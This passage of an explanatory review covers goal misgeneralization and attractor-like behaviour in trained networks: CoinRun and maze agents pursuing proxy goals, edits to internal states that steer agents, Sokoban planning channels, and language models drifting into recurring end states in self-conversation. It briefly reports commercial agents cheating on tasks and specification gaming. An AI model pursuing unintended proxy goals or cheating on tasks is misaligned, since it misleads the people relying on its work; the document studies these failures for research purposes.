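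For example, suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can end with this one. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 on each, the policy's average reward there is more than 0.5 below the best possible. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

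The second theorem concerns a different kind of training, based on regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy gets in a level and the most that any policy could get there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of its way, so the adversary keeps giving it those levels. The theorem states that if training brings the worst-case regret within some margin of the minimum, the policy's reward in deployment will be within that margin of the best possible, whichever levels turn up. This is because some policy gets the best possible reward in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward in them is correct.

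The team tested both kinds of training in three simple grid games in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, a mouse given ordinary training went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore depends on the game, and the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is not always enough.

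Regret-based training needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. Every version tested taught the mouse to go for cheese in the corner game when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version, which could also edit levels and had access to the highest possible reward in each, worked well in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. In practice, an adversary would have to estimate that reward. In the keys-and-chests game, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when its estimate was the best reward the agent had achieved so far, because the agent rarely scored well by chance on distinguishing levels. With no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

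### Ambiguity and interference

None of these researchers compares a proxy goal with a mixture state, and the two arise for different reasons.

Whenever the CoinRun agent reached the coin during training, it also reached the end of the level. Each reward therefore reinforced going to the end as much as going to the coin, and the agent lost no reward by pursuing the wrong goal. By contrast, nobody stored "Walter, grey", the mixture state in the sixteen-neuron network. It is stable because three stored patterns overlap and share connections.

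The mixture state has higher energy than a stored pattern, so the two differ in the quantity the network lowers during recall. In CoinRun, the proxy and the intended goal earned exactly the same reward in training, so more training on the same levels would not favor the coin.

The analogy is closer when a few training levels distinguish the two goals. Pursuing the proxy then earns slightly less reward than pursuing the intended goal, but training may still produce an agent that pursues the proxy, much as a network may settle in a mixture state even though deeper minima exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training helped slightly in the dish game. One difference remains, which is that training settles on a set of weights, while a memory network settles into a running state.

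Chance also affects the two systems differently. Storing the same patterns again always produces the same mixture states, though the order of updates can determine which existing attractor the memory reaches. Retraining an agent with a new seed can produce a different policy, one that prefers a different object.

Adding more material also affects the two systems differently. Storing enough extra patterns in a memory removes its mixture states, but storing still more destroys recall. Adding varied levels weakens a proxy goal because pursuing it then earns less reward. This effect depends on the kind of level rather than the number, since a hundred thousand levels with the coin at the right left the ambiguity intact, while moving the coin in a small fraction of them removed much of it. The CoinRun agent's failure was not caused by an overfull network, so a memory's load has no obvious counterpart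 here.

An associative memory can fail in a way that is closer to CoinRun when a designer stores damaged copies of one pattern and relies on a blend to recover the original. A majority vote at each neuron removes damage that differs from copy to copy. But if every copy has the same flaw, the blend keeps it, and adding more such copies doesn't help. Nothing in the data distinguished the flaw from the original pattern, just as nothing in the CoinRun levels distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. The failure comes from the examples, not from interference between unrelated patterns. The remedies still differ, because a vote needs sound copies to be in the majority, while a reward can give a small share of levels much more weight.

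### Going right or going to the wall

A mixture state is one fixed pattern of neuron activity, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a policy that gets it past obstacles in new places to the far end of levels it has never seen. Koch and colleagues' network had no memory and saw only the current frame, so it carried no internal state from one frame to the next that could settle. The agent's position in the level converged instead. Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory component and failed in the same way, which suggests that the failure does not depend on whether the network carries such a state.

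A sceptic might say that the agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right and some reflexes for jumping over things. Koch and colleagues themselves suggest that training favoured the proxy because "move right" is a simple rule. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent with this habit and an agent trying to reach the end would behave almost identically.

In a revised version of their paper from 2022, Koch and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going in all 114 trials. This favours the explanation that the agent had a habit of moving right, since an agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there. The result isn't conclusive, because collecting the coin ended the level in training, so the agent never had to learn what to do after arriving. They also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward responded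 strongly to the end wall. That part helps with training but does not choose actions, so it could assign the wall a high value even if the agent had only learned to move right.

The revised paper also includes a formal test for distinguishing an agent from a "device". A system counts as an agent if its movements are easier to predict by assuming that it is heading for some location than by assuming that it follows a fixed table of responses to whatever is in front of it. The researchers applied the test to artificial paths on a small grid, which they constructed to imitate different kinds of failure. They did not apply it to the trained CoinRun network, so the results do not settle what that network learned.

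Levels with detours would provide better evidence. An experimenter could train an agent on levels where it sometimes has to go left to get around a barrier, but where the coin is still always at the right-hand end, so that the agent learns to turn back. In new levels with the coin moved, an agent trying to reach the end would take unfamiliar detours to get there, while one with a habit of moving right would tend to get stuck. A maze agent from the same study came closer to passing such a test. After training with cheese always in the upper right corner, it reached that corner in new mazes, even though the route there often leads away from the corner.

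The changed-consequences test requires more than this. Suppose someone reverses the controls after training, so that the command for "right" moves the character left. The network has no memory, so it cannot detect the change by comparing frames, and it keeps choosing commands by the same rule. It therefore fails the test while it runs, as the Hopfield network does. But if someone reversed the controls before training, the reward would favour a policy that gave the opposite command. The agent's behaviour, unlike a mixture state, therefore depends on its consequences through training, whether we describe it as going right or as going to the wall.

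Researchers know that the reward in CoinRun was correct, but this is harder to establish for current commercial agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such cheating may come from a faulty reward that reinforced it during training, in which case it would be specification gaming and not a misgeneralized goal.

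## A maze solver and a Sokoban player whose internal states direct their moves

The CoinRun experiments left it unclear whether the agent was heading for the end wall or only moving right. Looking inside a network can help to settle such questions. If an internal state represents a place, and altering that state makes the agent go somewhere else, then the state helps to direct the agent's behaviour. Researchers have run such experiments on two networks, one that looks for cheese in mazes and one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

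### Cheese and corner in the maze solver

The maze solver comes from the same study as the CoinRun agent. Koch and colleagues trained fifteen versions, which differed in how close the cheese had to be to the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly examines the version trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at that corner. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode. The network has 3.5 million weights and, like the CoinRun agent, no memory.

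In new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two places parted at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned the proxy goal. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Removing the most useful one, the distance from the cheese to the corner, lowered accuracy to 75.9%.

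The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. They also suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the network pursue it, because the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its effect was absent or reversed in four of the other trained versions.

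The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. The researchers picked out by eye eleven channels that were active where the cheese was, then replaced their values with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

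Changing just one of the 32,768 values at this layer was often enough to redirect the agent. When Mini and colleagues set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent tended to go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

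These figures are per-step probabilities, not the chance of arriving. An agent that makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at each step completes a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3% of the time, though it may still arrive after detours. The agent was harder to send to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

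They also made broader edits. They computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and taking the difference in activity. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the agent played made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect. They computed a "top-right vector" by comparing activity on a maze with activity on a copy that had an open path further up into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

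A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly hides cheese at one location, since weakening a general tendency to seek cheese should work wherever the cheese is. In several mazes, the agent behaved the same whether the researchers subtracted the vector or removed the cheese from the picture, but in at least one maze the two changes had different effects. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes.

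Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the two edits to interfere. The examples are too few to show that the two tendencies never interfere, but they give no sign that the pursuit of the corner is a blend of other goals, the way a mixture state is a blend of stored patterns.

Each resting state in the warehouse cart set off one fixed action. The edited value in channel 55 instead marks a place, and the rest of the network chooses moves that lead there around any walls in the way. The mark does not sustain itself, so an internal state can evidently direct behaviour without being an attractor. The network recomputes everything from each new picture, and the researchers had to repeat the edit at every move.

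### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a trained network looks ahead in this game. Training rewarded the network for placing boxes and finishing levels, and penalized it slightly for each step. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure. It has three layers of 32 channels each, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Unlike the maze solver, it carries its internal state forward from one update to the next.

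The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold future moves. Each is a grid laid over the board, and many stand for one direction. If a "push right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches it will probably go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others reach up to about fifty moves ahead. The longer-range channels help when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the network can store the later push until the player has made the earlier one.

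In a simplified example of how a plan forms, a box stands on square 2 of a clear corridor and its target is square 5. The network first marks square 2 in a "push right" channel, because the box is there, and square 4, because a push from there would move the box onto the target. Further updates extend the first mark forward and the second backward until they meet on square 3. The channel then holds the complete plan to push the box right from squares 2, 3 and 4.

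The network extends a path using kernels, small tables of weights that it applies at every square to combine the values of neighbouring squares. The kernel for pushing right passes activity between a square and the one to its right, where the push would take the box, so it contains part of a model of what moves do. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity to the channel for a different direction. They have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

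Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing into them. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the path and erase it. In one large level, the path growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back towards the junction and weakened the path there. Another branch then grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a route through the wall.

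They tested this mechanism more widely on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

One of these functions is to choose between routes. When a box could go either down or right, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other at that square. The stronger channel soon shuts off the weaker one, and the choice spreads along the rest of the path. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight initial advantage determined the outcome. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They found path channels and extension kernels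 in four more networks trained with different random seeds, and most of these showed the same suppression.

### Altering the plan

Being able to read a plan from a network does not show that the network uses it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already examined the same network with probes, simple models trained to predict something from a network's activity. One probe predicted the player's future directions fairly well, scoring 72.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. But when the researchers used it to edit the network's activity, the player's move changed as intended in only 7.1% of cases. Edits made with a probe for the boxes' directions succeeded in 49.3% of cases.

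The 2025 study edited the channels directly at 10,000 points during play and counted an edit as successful if it could make the player take some alternative move. The two earlier probes had scored 20.7% and 82.5% on a similarly generous measure.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and player together | 88.1% |
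| Paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Paths of player | 53.2% |

The two highest figures are the least informative about planning, because those channels come just before the output and hold only the next move. The figure for the boxes' paths is more informative, because those channels contain pushes that may be many moves away. The figure for the player's paths is low partly because those paths matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where the player was pushing one.

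Taufeeque and colleagues also wiped the stored values of chosen channels, forcing the network to recompute them from the current picture. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

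Most of these edits changed a single move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed whole routes in a network of the same design. They built 200 levels that each had a short and a long route, then edited a few squares of the network's internal grid to make it prefer the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels. When the choice was between routes for a box, the edit worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of levels. Random edits of the same size succeeded at most about a third of the time on average. After a successful edit, the plan that the researchers decoded had usually changed along the whole route, not just at the edited squares.

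### Settling and planning

Like a Hopfield network, the Sokoban network repeats simple local updates, and rival possibilities compete until one prevails. Its plan also improves with more updates. When Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five moves before acting, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the plan they decoded became steadily more accurate. In the 2024 study, six extra waiting moves raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%.

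In some levels the player walks in a circle near the start without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing the player to wait for six moves eliminated about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that most of them give the plan extra time to develop.

These experiments do not show that the finished plan is an attractor. Taufeeque and colleagues write that competition between channels "stabilizes" the plan, but they did not hold the picture constant, disturb the finished plan slightly and check whether it came back. The closest evidence is from the 2024 study, where the researchers forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening. The network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This would be consistent with the better plan being stable, but the researchers had edited only one square, so the rest of the network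 may still have held the original plan. Success rates also fell slightly when the network had more than sixteen waiting moves, so the plan may not simply come to rest.

More importantly, a Hopfield network's connections record which neurons agreed in the stored patterns, while the Sokoban network's kernels record where a push takes a box. If a wall appears across the planned route, negative values appear there, the path behind it fades and another can grow. If a target moves, the backward path starts from a different square. Neither change alters the weights. Bush and colleagues give examples in which their agent revised its plan as walls appeared and disappeared, although walls never did this in training.

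A Hopfield network could also respond to a moved wall, since a changed wall is a changed cue and different cues can recall different memories. In principle, a designer could store many Sokoban boards with their solutions, and the network would recall a new plan whenever a wall moved to match another stored board. But it would have no reliable plan to recall for a board that nobody had stored, and might well produce a blend of several solutions that didn't solve any board. The Sokoban network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels that it had not seen in training and, with a modified output stage, some levels on much larger boards. It plans for a new board by applying the same model of pushes square by square.

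This means the network partly passes the changed-consequences test while it runs. When a new wall changes what a push achieves, the network changes its policy to suit. But the change has to be visible in the picture and fit the rules the network learned. If the game changed so that a push moved a box two squares, the kernels would still extend paths one square at a time, and the network would probably plan for the old game until it was retrained.

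*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a plan can also be an attractor in the strict sense. It proposes a network, the "spacetime attractor", as a theory of how the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, plans. Each neuron represents being at a certain place after a certain number of moves. Neurons support each other if one step leads from the first place to the second, and neurons that represent different places at the same time suppress each other. Inputs specify the agent's current place and which places will be rewarding at each future moment. Activity is diffuse at first and then settles on a continuous path towards the reward.

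In the version that Jensen and colleagues built by hand, the settled plan is a stable state with its own basin of attraction. When a short and a long path both led to the goal, the network settled on the short one unless it started close to the long one. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose the best moves in a task where rewards changed from moment to moment. These networks developed connections similar to those in the hand-built version, and the connections closely matched the map of their environment (a correlation of 0.91, versus 0.72 for maps of other environments). A weak disturbance left the plan unchanged. A stronger one at a single place on an alternative path switched the whole plan to that path, but the original plan returned once the disturbance ended.

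When the layout changed from trial to trial, a trained network received the wall positions as input, and each wall suppressed the neurons that represented moving through it. Inputs can therefore change which states are stable without changing the weights, whereas the cue in a Hopfield network only selects among states that are already stable.

One reviewer, in comments published with *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, objects that the reward inputs may already do most of the planning, because they specify where and when each reward will be available. This is a fair criticism if the theory is meant to explain the whole process, since something has to work out those inputs. But the network still had to find a route from them. In the hardest task, every place had a different reward at every moment, and the network needed a connected path with a high total, which sometimes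 meant giving up an immediate reward for a later one. Its connections encoded which moves were possible.

So whether a network settles does not determine whether it plans. The hand-built version also shows what an unintended attractor looks like in a network that plans. When it stayed on the long path, it was stuck in a stable state although a better one was available, much like a memory stuck in a mixture state. But the long path still led to the same reward, so the network was pursuing the goal it had been given with a poor plan. An agent with a proxy goal may have an excellent plan for the wrong goal. Jensen and colleagues do not discuss proxy goals, but their example suggests that getting stuck in the wrong attractor is a more natural explanation for inefficient behaviour than for competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

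The Sokoban network shows a mild version of both problems. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with two routes, of lengths 13 and 7, and wrote both into its internal state, leaving each two squares short of complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore favours whichever route connects first, even if that route is longer. In ordinary play, paths grow at a limited speed from both ends, so the shorter route usually connects first, and favouring the first route to connect rarely leads to a different choice from favouring the shorter one.

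This resembles a proxy goal, because two preferences agree in normal conditions and diverge only when someone intervenes. The researchers go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the strengths of the path channels act as a learned measure of value, which differs harmlessly from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, and it concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several complete plans and pick the best. Either way, the network still aims to put the boxes on the targets, as its designers intended, and its unintended preference concerns only how to get them there.

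### A language model in a grid world

A Sokoban network's internal grid matches the board, so researchers know roughly where to look for a plan. Language models are harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through grids presented as text. The model could see the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

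Arghal and colleagues give several reasons why behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals. An agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to reach it. An agent with an unintended goal may behave well as long as that is useful to it. An agent may also make a move that is wrong on the real grid but sensible given its mistaken picture of the grid. An observer who compares its moves only with the best possible ones would count that as a lack of direction.

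One of their behavioural tests illustrates the difficulty. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. A key-seeking goal would explain this, but the model reached its real goal in 98.9% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games in its training data. The behaviour doesn't show whether that association amounts to a second goal.

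To find out how the model represented the grid, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The decoded maps were correct for about 70% to 75% of squares. They often marked several squares near the goal as the goal, and they captured walls poorly. But the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

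The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on its own decoded map, and 82.5% matched. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many apparent failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction. The 57.9% is hard to judge without knowing how often a random wrong move would also fit the map, since two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal. The model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid slightly more often, at about 87% on average, so the decoded map must leave out some information that the model used.

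The model's activity also held some information about its upcoming moves. Using activity from before the model reasoned, a decoder identified the next move 41.5% of the time and the next five moves in order 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and about 0.1% for random guessing. Using activity from after the model reasoned, the decoder identified the next move 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves, and the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid towards the immediate choice.

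The study lacks an edit like the one to channel 55 in the maze solver. The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Replacing a single layer's activity at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computed from the text of the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the result does not show whether the decoded map guides its moves.

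## Recurring end states in conversations between language models

When two copies of a language model talk to each other without a human, each reply becomes the other copy's input. These conversations often drift towards the same kind of ending, however they began. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, as an associative memory's connections do during recall. Of the unintended behaviours in large trained models, this is the closest to a literal spurious attractor.

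### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

Anthropic reported the best-known example in its 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model. Its researchers connected two copies and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or near-empty messages that stood for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

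Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not intentionally trained the model for it. In automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of these, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model began by laying out a darknet network and ended with a few lines in the style of a Zen text. The model can therefore reach this state from very different starting points, though in most of these tests it did not.

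In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish say that the blissful ending is the default, though prompts can steer the model elsewhere. If the copies start on some topic, they reach a natural stopping point, thank each other for the discussion and then drift toward it. Bowman had also written instructions meant to produce a darker kind of conversation he had seen online, full of prophecies about the end of the world. He got almost none of that, and the blissful ending kept appearing instead.

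### Where other models end up

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same state in seven other models. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", and another model sorted each stage of the conversation into one of six phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them.

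Lopez-Sola and colleagues infer from the agreement between models from four developers that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue, not from any particular model or prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the three models that did not reach the state. The agreement could also come from something common to the models' training data, which may include text by or about earlier models. The prompt may also have contributed, since each copy was told that it was talking to another AI and could pursue any idea "that calls to you".

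Conversations between copies of other models end differently. In early 2026, researchers had copies of many models talk to each other for 30 turns, starting from each of five open-ended prompts. Most of the leading models had a typical ending that was roughly the same whatever the prompt. GPT-5.2 designed systems, writing version after version of some procedure, and Grok's conversations turned into excited word salad. When GPT-5.2 was asked to talk about rock climbing, the conversation began normally but ended with the copies repeating the same two short lines about how gyms grade their routes. Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no typical ending, although some of its conversations got stuck in repeated goodbyes.

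### Measuring the end regions

Descriptions like these depend on someone's judgement of what a conversation is about. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured the endings instead. They used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Nvidia. Each conversation opened with a neutral statement on one of 20 controversial topics. For 20 turns, one participant argued for a position and the other against it, using reasons the researchers supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 ran for only 10 turns because of its cost.

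The researchers used SBERT, a program that produces similar lists of numbers for texts with similar meanings, to convert each reply into a list of 384 numbers. They then subtracted the topic's average list from each one so that differences between topics would not drive the result. A debate's ending is the point in 384-dimensional space given by the list for its final reply.

To see whether each model had its own end region, they calculated a basin separation score for debates between copies of the same model:

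S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endings from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an ending of A and an ending of B, the model whose endings are closest to A's. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above one to mean that a model's endings are separate from those of its nearest neighbour.

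However, the score can't fall below one. If D is the distance between the two centres, then d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², so

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A).

Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2 against each other. Four of the eight models scored lower: Claude Opus 4.5 (1.84), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81), Grok 4.1 (1.55) and Nemotron (1.50). A low score alone doesn't show whether two sets of endings overlap, because sets that are separate in one direction can be widely scattered in many others. A high score can come partly from a neighbour whose endings are widely scattered.

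Other results in the paper are more persuasive. The paths of different models began in a shared region and moved apart over the turns. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned sides did not cause it. When the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds, the conversations returned to similar regions.

This shows that the endings recur, but not that they are stable, so Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like". A test of stability would have to interrupt a conversation after it had settled, for instance with a message on an unrelated subject, and check whether it returned to the same region. Some models may also need more than twenty turns to settle.

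Pairing different models is closer to a disturbance, although it lasts for the whole conversation. Across 17 pairs, the two participants' endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to its own copy. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up slightly further apart. Some models also moved more than others. On a scale from 0, where a model keeps its usual ending, to 1, where it moves all the way to its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do so more as well.

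An ending that lies between those of two models has a different cause from a mixture state. A mixture state comes from several patterns sharing one set of connections, whereas this ending comes from two models with separate weights taking turns adding to the text. Models also moved off the line between the two usual endings by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the distance between them, so the result isn't a simple blend.

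### A running state made of text

The transcript is the state that settles in these conversations. Each reply depends on the transcript so far and extends it, so the transcript corresponds to the on and off values of the neurons in a Hopfield network. The conversation converges from many starting points, so it fits at least part of Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

These conversations differ from a Hopfield network in two ways. First, the network overwrites its state and can return to exactly the same one, while a transcript only grows. Usually a theme and a style recur. The closest thing to a literal attractor is a verbatim loop, like GPT-5.2's two lines about climbing grades. Second, nobody has found a quantity that falls with every reply, as energy falls with every update in a Hopfield network. Nothing guarantees that a conversation will settle, and some of Olmo's were still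 moving on to new material after 30 turns.

### Small biases that compound

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) explains the Claude ending without appealing to what the model wants. The essay compares it to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a picture exactly, then fed the copy back in, hundreds of times. Whoever was in the original picture gradually turned into a grotesque caricature of a Black person. The essay suggests that this came from a slight bias towards adding diversity, too weak to notice in any one image. Claude may have an equally slight bias towards spiritual subjects, which does not show when someone asks it about flatworm genetics but builds up when it keeps responding to itself.

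Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce a stable ending. Suppose each reply keeps 90% of the previous message's spiritual lean and adds one unit of its own. The lean then settles at 10 units, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A conversation that starts at zero reaches 9.6 units after 30 replies. If someone changes the subject and resets the lean to zero, it climbs back. If an assigned task keeps the replies on topic, so that only half the lean carries over, the lean settles at 2 units and might go unnoticed. A bias in each reply can therefore create an attractor ten times as strong, even though no reply is written to produce that outcome.

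Bowman thinks the compounding account is about right. Fish agrees that we should expect some extreme but would not have guessed this one. He also points out that the conversations pass through phases. Discussion of consciousness becomes more speculative, then turns into manic joy, and finally fades into near-silence. If the models were just amplifying their first tendency, they should produce ever deeper philosophy. If they were amplifying the joy, it should not die down.

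The phases rule out a model in which a single quantity climbs steadily, but they don't rule out compounding in general. Several interacting tendencies could produce the phases. For example, thanking someone tends to close a subject, and a short reply gives the other copy less to respond to. Nobody has tested this explanation. Ko and Geiping's results suggest that amplification has limits. When they gave both copies the neutral role, each model's opinion settled at its own characteristic level instead of becoming more and more extreme.

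### Whether the ending reveals a preference

Alternatively, a model that can talk about anything, with no one else directing the conversation, may always end up in the same state because it likes being there. Some evidence supports this reading. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 a hundred times what it would most like to talk about or work on if it could choose anything. "Consciousness" was the most common theme in its answers. When Anthropic showed the model transcripts of its conversations with itself, it described them as joyful and said they should continue.

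The model's own account is weak evidence, though. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, found that simple changes in prompting could make the model either insist it was a person or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare.

The model's choices are more informative, and they fit less well with the idea that it prefers the blissful phase. Anthropic also ran conversations in which either copy could end the exchange at any time. The copies usually stopped after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but typically had not reached the blissful phase. If they had been trying to reach it, they could have carried on. The model used the same option sensibly elsewhere, leaving simulated users who made harmful requests sooner than those who wanted help with code.

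In a separate test, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks. It avoided harmful tasks and favoured open-ended ones but showed no consistent preference between topics. The topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, so the test could have missed a preference for spiritual themes.

None of this rules out a preference that appears only after the conversation reaches the blissful phase. At turn seven, a model might not predict that phase, but it might still choose to prolong it at turn 30. Such a preference would differ from a goal that guides the conversation there.

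### Falling back on pretraining or on a character

One proposed explanation for the bias is that long conversations between copies are so unlike anything in a model's later training that it falls back on habits, such as repetition, from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learned to predict text from many sources. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of how limited the effect of later training can be. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a data file instead of writing a poem.

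If these endings were a relapse into pretraining, one would expect them to become rarer as post-training moved the model further from it. Public intermediate versions of Olmo allow a partial check of this, and the results are mixed. Versions from early in post-training repeated themselves heavily, but much of what they repeated was offers of help, which are typical of assistants rather than of text in general. Meditative endings became more common during reinforcement learning, the final stage, and appeared in four of five runs at one late point.

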